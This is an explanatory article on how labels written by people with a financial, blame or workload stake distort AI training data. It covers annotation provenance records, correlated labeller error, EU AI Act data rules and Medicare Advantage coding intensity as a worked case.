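# Training AI on labels written by people with a stake in the account

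## Labels as reports by people with a stake

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce or that its developers score it against. A chest X-ray may be labelled "pneumonia", a forum post "abusive", and a pair of chatbot replies "the first is better". Engineers often call labels "ground truth". *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, defines ground truth as the labels people *assume* to be correct.

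A person wrote each label, or the account it was taken from, and many of these people have a stake in what they write. An author's stake is whatever the author gains or loses by writing one label rather than another: money, blame, workload or influence. A clinician's diagnosis can change what an insurer pays. A police officer's report describes the officer's own conduct. Auditors judge the accounts of firms that pay them, and people who rate chatbot answers may have views on how chatbots ought to behave. The problem with training on such labels is that the file usually contains the label but not the true state, meaning what was actually the case.

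### What a model does with a label

In supervised training, developers give a model many labeled examples. The model outputs a prediction for each, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. This procedure never uses the true state of the case. With the usual loss functions and enough data, the model's output approaches the probability that an author would *write* "positive" for a case that looks like this one. That equals the probability that the case *is* positive only if authors label cases accurately. Developers then test the model on examples they held back, but the same authors normally labeled those too, so a model that has learned their slant scores better because of it.

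Preference training, which developers use to shape how chatbots answer, starts with a rater reading two outputs and picking one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each output a score r and puts the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. The main model is then trained to produce outputs with high scores. A slant in the raters' choices can pass into the scores and from there into the main model's behaviour. The last step may enlarge the slant, because training pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model overrates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training. The paper is about raters whose condition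 changes while they work, but a slant from raters with a stake in the account would enter the model the same way.

### From event to label

In *Records as Phenomena*, Stanley Raffel described the ordinary idea of a record, in which an event is supposed to produce its record and the recorder is supposed to have no part in producing the event. In practice, several people stand between the event and the record. Somebody perceives the event, that person or a colleague writes an account, a clerk or a program turns the account into a code from a fixed list, and a developer turns the code into a training label. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) mapped most of this chain for the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes, as American hospitals use it. They treated the patient's disease as the true value and the code as a measurement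 of it, and looked for error at every step.

Perception is unreliable even without a stake. A transient ischaemic attack, for example, is a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain, and when O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm one. The diagnosis depended on what the patient mentioned and what the doctor thought to ask, and doctors agreed with each other about 57% of the time. A stake affects perception by directing attention, since someone who gains from finding a condition asks about it, orders the test and looks twice.

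Wording and omission matter most in the written account. O'Malley and colleagues cite a study of 1,829 records at US veterans' hospitals that attributed over 40% of physicians' errors to omissions. An author can leave out a detail that counts against a label without writing anything false. Wording also affects coding. Two doctors may correctly describe the same stroke, one as an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and the other as a "cerebrovascular accident", and so lead the coder to different codes. Where several codes are defensible, a hospital has reason to prefer the one that pays most. Upcoding goes beyond choosing among defensible codes and records more or graver diagnoses than the patient's condition supports. In an example from O'Malley and colleagues, changing a urinary tract infection to septicaemia raised the payment by more than $2,000.

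The developer's step is easy to overlook because it looks technical. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build hospital prediction models, notes that coders typically assign codes after discharge, for reimbursement, without recording when the doctor made the diagnosis. Several codes can denote one disease, so the developer has to decide which count as a positive, and a developer who needs a good test score also has a stake in that decision.

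To measure how much goes wrong along the way, a researcher has to know the true state. For *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems*, Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2004) trained 45 people to act out four common outpatient conditions, sent them to see physicians, and then checked the administrative data. The correct main diagnosis appeared for 57% of visits. Misdiagnosis accounted for 13 percentage points of the shortfall, missing forms for 8 and wrongly entered data for 22, so roughly two-thirds of the loss came after the physician had reached a view. The study did not test anybody's motives, but it gives an idea of how much room there is for motives to affect what gets recorded.

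### A stake without a lie

People with a stake in a label can bias it without intending to. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offender files on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. The researchers led some to believe that the defence had hired them, and others that the prosecution had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that means the average prosecution-side expert scored offenders higher than about 80% of defence-side experts did. Both groups scored the same files, so differences between offenders cannot explain the gap. Murrie, one of the researchers, notes in the Association for Psychological Science's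 *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in this work try to be objective, and that not every expert in the study showed the effect.

Organisations have stakes as well. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967), in *"Good" Organizational Reasons for "Bad" Clinic Records*, gave an early account of how this affects files. He and his colleagues examined the records of 661 cases to learn how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. The records almost always gave the patient's sex, and they gave age in 91% of cases, but occupation in only 39%. They identified the clinician at the intake interview in 99.7%. One would expect the patient's motivation for therapy to matter a good deal for selection, but the coders could read it directly from the file in only 28% of cases, and in 32% they found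 nothing, even by inference.

Part of the reason is that some information takes more effort to collect. Staff can tell a patient's age at a glance, but they need an interview to get a work history. Garfinkel doubted, though, that a bigger budget or a stricter manager would fix the problem. Staff don't know who will later consult a file or why, and they know that being candid could harm careers and the clinic. Even a conscientious clinician may distort a case by making it fit the boxes on a form.

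Garfinkel's main explanation contrasts two ways of reading a file. In an actuarial reading, the file is like a record of instalment payments, whose fixed terms and running balance let any trained stranger see what happened and whether an entry is missing. The clinic's files were hopeless when read this way, and Garfinkel wondered why staff kept such poor records so diligently. In a contractual reading, the file is a stock of fragments from which a clinician could, if asked, put together a case that the clinic and the patient had dealt with each other properly. This reading explains the diligence, because the clinic had to answer to courts, the state and the university, and research came second.

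Garfinkel studied one clinic and compared its files with what researchers needed, not with what had happened to the patients. He could therefore show that the files had gaps and give a plausible reason for them, but not measure how often the files were false. Later interviews support his explanation. Dutch elderly care physicians told the interviewers for *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians* that they keep records to secure funding, to satisfy the inspectorate and to have a justification ready if someone complains. One admitted to writing a lot down "just in case". Research and quality improvement were less important reasons for them.

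Garfinkel also noticed that clinicians could read the files easily because they knew the people, the routines and the episodes that nobody had written down. A model trained on the text lacks that knowledge. In 1991, Johan van der Lei concluded that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected, a rule that *Three controversies in health data science* recounts as the "1st Law of Medical Informatics". Taken literally, it would rule out most training on health records. Hospitals instead now employ specialists to make clinical documentation fuller for administrative datasets, as Pine and Bossen describe in *Good organizational reasons for better medical records*. Whether the fuller records are also more accurate depends on the purpose of the added detail.

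### Wrong labels and missing cases

Random errors, such as a coder's typo or a clerk's misreading of a doctor's handwriting, have no consistent direction across many records. A model trained on enough examples can mostly learn despite them.

Systematic error skews results in one direction, and it can have nothing to do with anyone's interests. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites research in which pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Collecting ten times as many readings would not remove that bias.

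Error that depends on the author's stake is a special case of systematic error. The label may change when the payment rule changes, or when someone on another contract writes it, even though the patient has not changed. Diagnoses under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, are the best-studied example. Such error is easier to detect, since one can look for labels that change with payment. But a model trained under one payment rule keeps making that rule's errors after the rule changes.

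Checking existing labels for errors won't reveal cases that were never recorded. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had captured harm events identified in its earlier review. Hospitals returned surveys about 266 events, and 49% of these were absent from their incident reporting and surveillance systems, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 captured events that they were required to report to outside authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. If a developer treats absence from the incident system as a negative label, the model learns that about half of the harmed patients were unharmed.

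A hospital has reasons to keep its count of patient harm events low. But staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The figures don't show whether staff honestly disagreed about the definition of harm or used one that happened to suit the hospital.

You also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which of these problems a data set has. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four Tasmanian emergency departments, reviewers judged 66.8% of codes accurate and 4.3% incorrect, with more than a quarter in between, and they agreed with each other on accuracy in 69.3% of cases. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* cites a review in which sensitivity for heart attacks, the share of true cases that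 are labeled positive, ranged from 36% to 94%. Sensitivity varied partly because researchers consulted different diagnosis fields and defined the disease more or less strictly.

### Why more labellers may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several for each case and take the majority; *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) calls this the most prevalent way to resolve disagreement between annotators. Suppose three labellers each err on 20% of cases, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

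3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three labellers each mislabel 20% of cases and their errors are independent, taking the majority label reduces the error rate to 10.4%. Five labellers would reduce it to 5.8%. But if the labellers share a motive and err on the same cases, the majority label is the same as any one labeller's, and the error rate stays at 20% however many such labellers there are.

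Real groups probably fall in between. Suppose a common motive misleads all three labellers on 10% of cases, and each also errs independently on one in nine of the rest, so that each is again wrong on 20% of cases overall. The majority is then wrong on about 13.1% of cases, and adding more labellers of the same kind can't bring this below 10%.

Agreement between labellers, a common measure of quality, is misleading here. The three independent labellers all agree on 52% of cases, while the three with the shared motive agree on every case. By this measure thealigned group's labels look far better, but they are worse after the vote.

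Labellers can make the same error without coordinating. Munir and colleagues describe data workers in precarious jobs who give the answers they think the requester wants, because a rejected answer costs them money. They also report that workers who check a machine's suggestion tend to confirm it if it looks plausible, so those who see the same wrong suggestion tend to make the same mistake. Some methods go beyond voting by estimating how reliable each labeller is and weighting their labels accordingly, but Li and colleagues point out that these methods generally assume forms of noise that exclude a bias common to all labellers.

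Collecting more *cases* can fail too. Li and colleagues trained models to detect offensive language using 1,471 Twitter posts, each judged by about ten crowd workers. For each post, they kept only the judgement of the worker with the largest bias against African American English. As they added labelled posts, the model's accuracy gap between dialects seemed to close when they measured it against those labels, but widened when they measured it against a more careful set. They designed this as a worst case, and the careful set was itself a majority vote by workers told to consider context. Even so, a developer with only the first set of labels would have recorded an improvement while the problem grew.

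### Ten thousand invented records

In an invented data set of 10,000 records, each with a positive or negative label, authors who earn more for a positive label wrote half the records, and authors who earn the same either way wrote the other half. In both halves, 20% of cases are truly positive, and the authors label 90% of those cases positive (their sensitivity). The halves differ only in the false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases labeled positive, which is 15% with the stake and 5% without.

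The reported rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus (1 − the true rate) times the false positive rate. This is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% when the labelers have a stake, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% when they don't.

| | Authors who earn more for a positive | Authors who earn the same either way |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Truly positive cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True positives with a positive label | 900 | 900 |
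| True negatives with a positive label | 600 | 200 |
| All positive labels | 1,500 (30%) | 1,100 (22%) |
| Labels that match the true state | 4,300 (86%) | 4,700 (94%) |

The stake raises the rate of positive labels by eight points, from 22% to 30%. Labels from authors without a stake avoid this distortion but still overstate the true rate by two points, because they include 200 false positives and miss only 100 cases. Among the positive labels, 40% are wrong where the author had a stake and 18% where the author had none. A model that reproduced every label exactly would score 100% against the labels but be wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 cases.

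The harm from the extra false positives depends on where they fall. If they are spread evenly over the negative cases, a model may still rank cases in roughly the right order and only overestimate their probabilities. If they cluster among the borderline cases, where an author has the most latitude, the model learns to classify borderline cases as positive.

The example also assumes that both halves have the same true rate, which is rarely the case in real data. Suppose instead that all authors had the 5% false positive rate, and that those who were paid more for positives saw a higher proportion of ill people, about 29.4%. The reported rates would again be 30% and 22%. If the file does not record who wrote which label, even that difference is lost, leaving only 2,600 positives in 10,000 records.

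## Recording who wrote each label and what they stood to gain

A developer can't tell the two halves of the invented data set apart without a column for the author. The first step is therefore to record each label's provenance, meaning who produced it, when, for what purpose, under what rules and with what tools. This record doesn't correct the labels by itself, but most tests for distortion start by comparing groups of authors.

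### The fields to keep

| Field | What to enter | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Author code | A stable code for the person, team or program | Comparing authors who handle similar cases |
| Role | Treating doctor, billing coder, supervisor and so on | Finding the step at which a label changed |
| Employer | Whoever pays the author, including any contractor | Comparing people who do the same work for organisations with different interests |
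| Payment rule | What each label earns, for whom, and between which dates | Testing whether labels move when the rule changes |
| Purpose | Treatment, billing, legal defence, research | Judging whether the label means what the model's users will take it to mean |
| Time relative to the event | Date of the event and date of writing, separately | Separating first accounts from those that people wrote after a complaint or a bad outcome |
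| Later edits | Every version, with editor and date | Recovering the first version and seeing which way the edits run |
| Drafting software | Product and version, and the draft before the author changed it | Separating the author's slant from the program's, for example in AI-drafted clinical notes and police reports |
| Party to the event | Whether the account covers the author's own conduct | Comparing participants' accounts with those of bystanders |

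If several people handled a label, each needs an entry, because their stakes may differ.

The payment rule is the easiest field to get wrong. When a diagnosis raises a hospital's income but not the doctor's salary, the payment influences the doctor only through pressure from managers, if at all. The trigger for payment also matters. A worker paid by the hour has no direct reason to prefer one label to another, but a worker paid five cents per *accepted* answer has a reason to guess what the customer wants.

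### Turning the fields into a table of stakes

The developer first groups authors who worked under the same rules at the same time. A doctor who moved from a salary to a bonus scheme belongs to one group before the move and another after it. For each group and each label, the developer then asks which answer earns the author more money, which exposes the author to blame and which saves work, and writes down the expected direction of error. The developer should do this before looking at the label rates, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards.

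The entries below are guesses from common working arrangements, for later tests to confirm or refute.

| Author and label | Which answer pays | Which exposes the author to blame | Which saves work | Expected direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician whose employer earns more for sicker patients: "has this chronic condition" | Yes | "No" if the patient deteriorates; "yes" if an inspector finds no support for it | Whatever the previous note had | Too many positives, including old diagnoses that no longer apply |
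| Police officer who used force: "the person resisted" | Neither, directly | "No", which leaves the force harder to justify | "Yes", if "no" would prompt a review | Too many positives |
| Auditor whose client is the audited firm: "the accounts have a serious problem" | "No", which helps to keep the client | "No" if the firm then collapses | "No", since "yes" means more testing and more argument | Too few positives, perhaps less so where collapse looks likely |
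| Moderator whose score depends on matching a reviewer: "this post breaks the rules" | Whichever answer the reviewer would give | Usually "no", if the post later causes a scandal | The answer that needs less explanation | Towards the reviewer's habits, and towards "yes" on risky posts |

Each row covers one label because the same author can be biased in different directions on different questions. A clinician who records too many diagnoses that pay well may record too few injuries that the hospital caused.

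Where the stakes conflict, rough arithmetic helps. Take an author who could write a false "yes" instead of a true "no". Let m be the extra money, w the value of the work saved, q the chance that somebody detects the error, and b what detection would cost the author. The false "yes" is worth writing, in this narrow sense, if

m + w > q × b

Suppose the diagnosis brings in $300, saves no work and carries a $5,000 penalty if detected. With a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100 and the author gains $200. At 8%, the expected penalty is $400 and the author loses $100. The table should therefore include the inspection rate as well as the price.

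The formula assumes that authors calculate what they stand to gain, but many don't. The forensic experts who scored offenders differently depending on who they thought had hired them may not have realized they were doing it. The sum is therefore a reason to look for error in one direction, but a sum below zero doesn't show that the labels are sound. If the stakes seem evenly matched, "unclear" is an acceptable entry. Groups with no apparent stake also need a row, because later tests will use them for comparison.

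### What researchers report about their labellers

Published papers rarely contain enough information to fill in such a table. For *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) examined 164 papers, most of them from a preprint server, found by searching for machine-learning work on Twitter posts. Five students read each paper independently and settled disagreements in discussion, and at least two team members rechecked every answer. New human labels had been collected for 74 of the papers. Of these, 18 (24%) did not specify who the labellers were, and 33 (45%) did not give the number of labellers. Eleven used crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, and none reported what the workers earned.

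In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) looked beyond Twitter research, since that field might be unusually careless. They drew 200 papers at random, in three broad groups of disciplines, from 25,883 that appeared between 2013 and 2018, and judged that 45 of them used new human labels. Nineteen of the 45 (42%) gave no information about who did the labelling, and 31 (69%) gave none about compensation. In ten of the remaining 14, the labellers were the paper's own authors, and in four they were volunteers or explicitly unpaid, so none of the 45 papers reported paying a labeller money. The ten matter because researchers who label their own data usually hope that their classifier will do well.

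Another 58 papers relied entirely on labels that somebody else had made. Medical papers often took diagnoses from patient records. Some explained who had made the diagnosis and by what criteria, while others never stated that a person had made it. In such cases, the person with a stake is a clinician or coder whom the paper doesn't mention.

These are small samples of fairly old papers, and the readers often disagreed at first. In the second study, all of them gave the same initial answer for only 48% of items on average. They disagreed mostly because one reader had found a passage that others had missed. Researchers may also have kept records that they didn't mention in their papers, but someone who reuses the data has only what they released. Neither team asked whether the labellers had a stake in the answers, so the figures cover much more basic facts than the table of stakes requires.

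### Do the standard forms include incentives?

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known form for documenting data sets, borrowing the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions cover who created the data set and on whose behalf, who funded it, how the data collectors were compensated, and whether anyone verified data that people had reported. Gebru and colleagues say they did not design datasheets for tracking provenance.

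*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a form for documenting language data. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) give the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. Its section on annotators covers their age, gender, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status, languages, number and training. The suggested items don't include pay or employer.

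*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) has questions specifically for crowdsourced labels, including which platform the developers used, how much annotators earned, and whether the developers sought out or excluded particular perspectives. So two of the three forms include a question about pay, but none includes one about *which label* the pay favours. This gap matters in the paper's worked example, where imaginary developers accept that some annotators will quickly give whatever answers they think the developers want. The developers assume that these responses are "randomly distributed" and leave further analysis to users of the data. That assumption is unsafe because annotators' guesses about what developers want tend to coincide.

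All three forms also describe a data set as a whole, but testing for distortion requires knowing who wrote each label. A developer could attach the table of stakes to a datasheet and keep the nine fields in the data file. Giving the stake its own line on the standard form would help. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2021 study, recount that after medical journals adopted PRISMA, a checklist for reviews of research, authors reported more about their methods, but disproportionately the details on the checklist. They add that one group of researchers worried that authors were now leaving out other relevant details.

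### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union will legally require developers to keep parts of this record for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain sensitive uses and certain safety-related products. The Act's data-governance provision (European Commission, *Article 10*) requires developers to have suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data. These practices must cover how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also cover labelling, the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and possible biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

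A developer who trains a diagnostic model on billing codes would therefore have to address the codes' original purpose, which was billing, and the assumption that a code stands for a disease. The duty to address original purpose may not cover an auditor's opinion on a company, which is mostly not personal data, but the duty to address origin still would. The article doesn't mention label writers' pay or whether they took part in the event they labeled. A developer could probably satisfy its wording on origin by naming the hospital.

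These duties do not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services
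- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

There is also a grace period for systems lawfully put on the market before the relevant date. Further units of the same type and model can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A system trained in 2026 on labels of unknown origin could therefore remain on the market for years.

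The law also doesn't specify how to look for bias, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Their experiments give a reason to start with the labels. Using seven public data sets, they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, but changing labels could do far more, especially when other features in the data revealed who belonged to the group. The experiments concern bias against the people the labels describe, and they don't test whether label writers' incentives produce it.

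### Privacy, retaliation and authors who adapt

A file that links every label to a person, an employer and a pay scheme contains personal information about staff. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing annotators' demographics only for the data set as a whole, and as ranges where the group is small. This protects annotators but makes comparisons between them impossible. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the detailed fields, replace names with codes, and publish only group figures. Codes alone are not enough, because role, employer and hour would identify the only doctor on night duty at a small hospital.

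Employers may also use the file against authors. Díaz and colleagues cite reports that workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform lost their accounts after criticising Amazon, and that customers can block workers who offer feedback. In a hospital, a nurse who reports every injury would look worst in a table of injuries reported by each author, and punishing that nurse would discourage others from reporting. Someone other than the employer should therefore hold the key that links codes to names, and managers should not receive figures for individual authors.

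Even without punishment, people may write differently once they know they are being tracked. Some will take more care, and others will write more defensively, much as Garfinkel's clinic staff wrote with unknown future readers in mind. An officer who learns that developers discount accounts by participants could ask a colleague to sign the report. Monitoring staff without their knowledge would avoid this, but it is better to tell them what the file contains and record the date tracking began, so that a developer can compare labels from before and after.

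### When nobody kept the provenance

Some of this information can often be recovered from other records. Staff rosters give roles and employers, old contracts and fee schedules give payment rules, and system logs may preserve edits. The date an organisation installed a drafting program at least rules out its use in earlier records. Informal targets and conversations with managers usually can't be recovered. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), which adapts the datasheet for machine translation, omits the standard questions about labelling, who collected the data and what they were paid, on the grounds that an expert documenting somebody else's data set will rarely know the answers.

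Rebuilt fields contain mistakes, and these tend to hide the effect of a stake. Suppose the developer has to infer from rosters which half of the 10,000 invented records each label belongs to, and puts 20% of each half in the wrong one, regardless of what the label was. The apparent rates become

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 22% = 28.4%

0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 30% = 23.6%

The gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. If the two groups are the same size and a share e of each is put in the wrong group, the developer measures only (1 − 2e) times the true gap, which is zero at e = 50%. A small difference between rebuilt groups is therefore weak evidence that the stake had no effect.

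If even the groups cannot be recovered, measures from Ceccon and colleagues can detect some biases from the data set alone, but they compare groups of people in the data, not the people who wrote the labels. The alternative is a checked sample, in which someone without the author's stake measures a randomly chosen subset of cases again. It can show how often the labels are wrong and in which direction, but not whose incentives made them wrong. McMillan-Major and Bender advise stating explicitly what is missing. For stakes, this means entering "unknown" instead of leaving a blank, which a later user could read as "none".

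## Testing medical records where a diagnosis changes the payment

Once a file shows which payment rule applied to each label, a developer can compare the diagnoses recorded for similar patients under two different rules. If the patients are equally ill but the diagnosis rates differ, the difference comes from the recording. Medicare allows this comparison because it has long used two payment rules at the same time.

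The invented records from earlier help to show what such a gap contains. Call the true rate p, and assume it is the same in both groups. Then

gap = p × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (difference in false positive rate)

In the invented records p was 20%, sensitivity was equal and the false positive rates differed by 10 points, so the gap was 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Suppose instead that both groups had a false positive rate of 5%, but that the authors with no stake, having little reason to write everything down, caught only 50% of true cases while the paid authors caught 90%. The gap is again 8 points, from 0.2 × 40. A developer should prefer the labels from authors with no stake in the first case and the paid authors' labels in the second. The comparison can show that payment affects the labels, but it can't show whose labels are right, which is what much of the argument over American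 medical coding is about.

### How a diagnosis raises the payment

Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the services they perform, so an extra diagnosis on the claim usually earns them nothing. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative, in which 55% of eligible people enrolled in 2025, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). (MedPAC, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, advises the US Congress.) Here the government pays an insurer a yearly sum for each member:

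payment = base amount × risk score

The risk score is the sum of weights for age, sex and similar facts, and for groups of diagnoses from the previous year. Statisticians set the weights from spending in traditional Medicare, so that the average person there scores 1.0. In MedPAC's example, which uses 2022 values, Medicare paid the insurer $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if the insurer also reported vascular disease.

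Tying payments to diagnoses is meant to stop insurers from avoiding sick people. It works as intended only if a person would have the same recorded diagnoses whichever plan they joined.

The insurer has the stake, but a doctor usually writes the diagnosis, so insurers have found ways to influence what doctors write. Some send a form listing diagnoses they suspect and pay the doctor for completing it, or pay per code. Some buy the practice. Insurers can also add diagnoses themselves through chart reviews, in which their staff or software searches old notes for diagnoses that the doctor's office left off the claim. These additions raised payments for one in six members, according to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), and the doctor may never hear of them. A developer who trains on insurers' data is therefore partly training on labels from reviewers who never met the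 patient.

### Following whole counties

Simply comparing risk scores leaves the problem raised at the end of the invented example, since the private plans may have attracted sicker people. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, avoided this by tracking the average score of everyone in a county, whichever kind of insurance they had.

In a hypothetical county of 1,000 people with an average score of 1.00, 100 people move from traditional Medicare to private plans. If the plans record illness exactly as traditional Medicare does, the movers' scores don't change. The plans' average may rise or fall depending on who moved, but the county's total stays at 1,000 points. If the plans instead record 6.4% more illness for each mover, and the movers are of average health, the total rises to 1,006.4 and the county average to 1.0064, an increase that sorting people between insurers can't produce.

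More generally, if s is the share of people in private plans and ρ is the extra that plans record, the county average is about 1 + ρs, so the slope of the average against the share is ρ. Geruso and Layton used a period after a change in the law when enrolment grew quickly, but much faster in some counties than in others. They found that when the private share rose by 10 percentage points, the average score rose by 0.64 points. Dividing 0.64 by 10 gives ρ = 6.4%.

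Worsening health in the fast-growing counties could also have raised their average scores, but timing helps separate that from the effect of the plans' recording. Scores depend on the previous year's diagnoses, so someone who joins a plan this year has a score based on diagnoses recorded under traditional Medicare, and the plan's own recording affects the score a year later. The method therefore predicts when the county average should move as well as how far. The size of the effect also makes worsening health an unlikely explanation, because 39% of a county's people would have to become diabetic to raise its average score by 6.4% through illness alone.

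The difference grew to 8.7% by members' second year in a plan. It was largest, at 16%, in plans owned by doctors and hospitals, nearly three times the figure for plans without such ties. The "6% to 16%" often quoted from this paper is therefore mostly a range across kinds of plan, not a margin of error. Geruso and Layton argue that an insurer that wants more diagnoses has to get them from doctors, which is easier when both belong to one firm. More recent work cited by MedPAC is consistent with this. The risk scores of patients in private plans rose by 25% within two years of their primary care doctor joining a corporate practice, and by 35% within five. Neither their use of care nor risk scores calculated from their prescriptions rose to match.

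As a check, Geruso and Layton followed individual people in Massachusetts from commercial insurance into Medicare at 65. The gap in recorded illness between people who later chose private plans and those who chose traditional Medicare was stable before 65, then jumped by about as much as the county figures implied. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. The county method, for instance, would also attribute to plans any habit that doctors picked up from them and used with their traditional Medicare patients.

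Geruso and Layton call the whole gap "upcoding", including everything from useful extra check-ups to fraud. They measured coding intensity, which is the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for patients in a given state of health. Upcoding in the narrower sense, where the patient's condition doesn't support the diagnosis, is an unknown part of the gap.

### The dispute over its present size

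Since 2018, Congress has required the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to cut every private plan's risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset coding intensity. CMS has never cut them by more than the minimum. How much coding intensity remains after the cut is an open question.

In March 2025, MedPAC put coding intensity for that year at 16% above traditional Medicare, with 10% left after the adjustment. In March 2026 it put the figure for 2026 at 10%, with 4% left. The 5.9% cut applies to the inflated score, so the calculation is

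1.103 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.038

which leaves about 4%. To cancel the whole effect, CMS would have had to cut scores by 9.3%.

Most of the fall comes from a new version of the payment formula, V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. It dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that plans could easily use to raise payments. MedPAC also lowered its 2025 estimate for people without kidney failure from 16.4% to 12.5%. Actual V28 scores accounted for 1.8 points of that change, slower recent growth for another 1.8, and a technical correction for 0.3. For 2026, finishing the phase-in lowered the estimate by 2.9 points and another year's growth raised it by 0.7, bringing it to 10.3%.

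The Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, published a memo titled *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026). It describes a CMS figure of "just 1.5-2%" as a rebuttal of MedPAC's estimate. The figure comes from *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage*, a January 2026 paper by Albanese and three colleagues at CMS. They applied the V28 formula to diagnoses from 2022, before V28 was in use, to estimate how much coding intensity would have remained. So the memo compares a hypothetical 2022 under the new formula with MedPAC's estimate under the old one.

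| Estimate | Year | Payment formula | Before the 5.9% cut | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | 2022 | Old | 17% | 10% |
| CMS staff | 2022, recalculated | V28 | About 8%, working back from the next column | 1.5–2% |
| MedPAC, as of March 2025 | 2025 | Mixed | 16% | 10% |
| MedPAC, as of March 2026 | 2025 | Mixed | 12% | 6% |
| MedPAC, as of March 2026 | 2026 | V28 | 10% | 4% |

*MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026), co-written by former MedPAC vice-chair Paul Ginsburg, points out that CMS staff and MedPAC used the same method and both got 10% for 2022 under the old formula. The 2% and 4% estimates are separated by four years of growth. Growth of about half a point a year would account for the difference, and MedPAC measured 0.7 points between 2023 and 2024 under the old formula. The CMS paper also assumes that insurers would not have responded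 to the new rules, so Adler, Feyman and Ippolito think it probably overstates how much V28 achieves in practice (*Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, 2026).

So there is much less disagreement about measurement than the memo suggests, but there is a real disagreement about policy. In 2025 CMS judged the 5.9% cut sufficient, and AHIP, the insurers' trade group, welcomed the decision in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). For 2027, CMS stopped counting diagnoses from chart reviews that aren't linked to a visit, and expects this to reduce payments by 1.5%. In a February letter to the agency, MedPAC (2026) replied that the saving would be much smaller. It found that 80% of these reviews matched a visit by the same patient on the same dates, so insurers could add the link. Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare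 Part C and D Advance Notice* adds that even on CMS's own projections, the gap would shrink by 2.4 points in 2027, which is less than MedPAC thinks is left.

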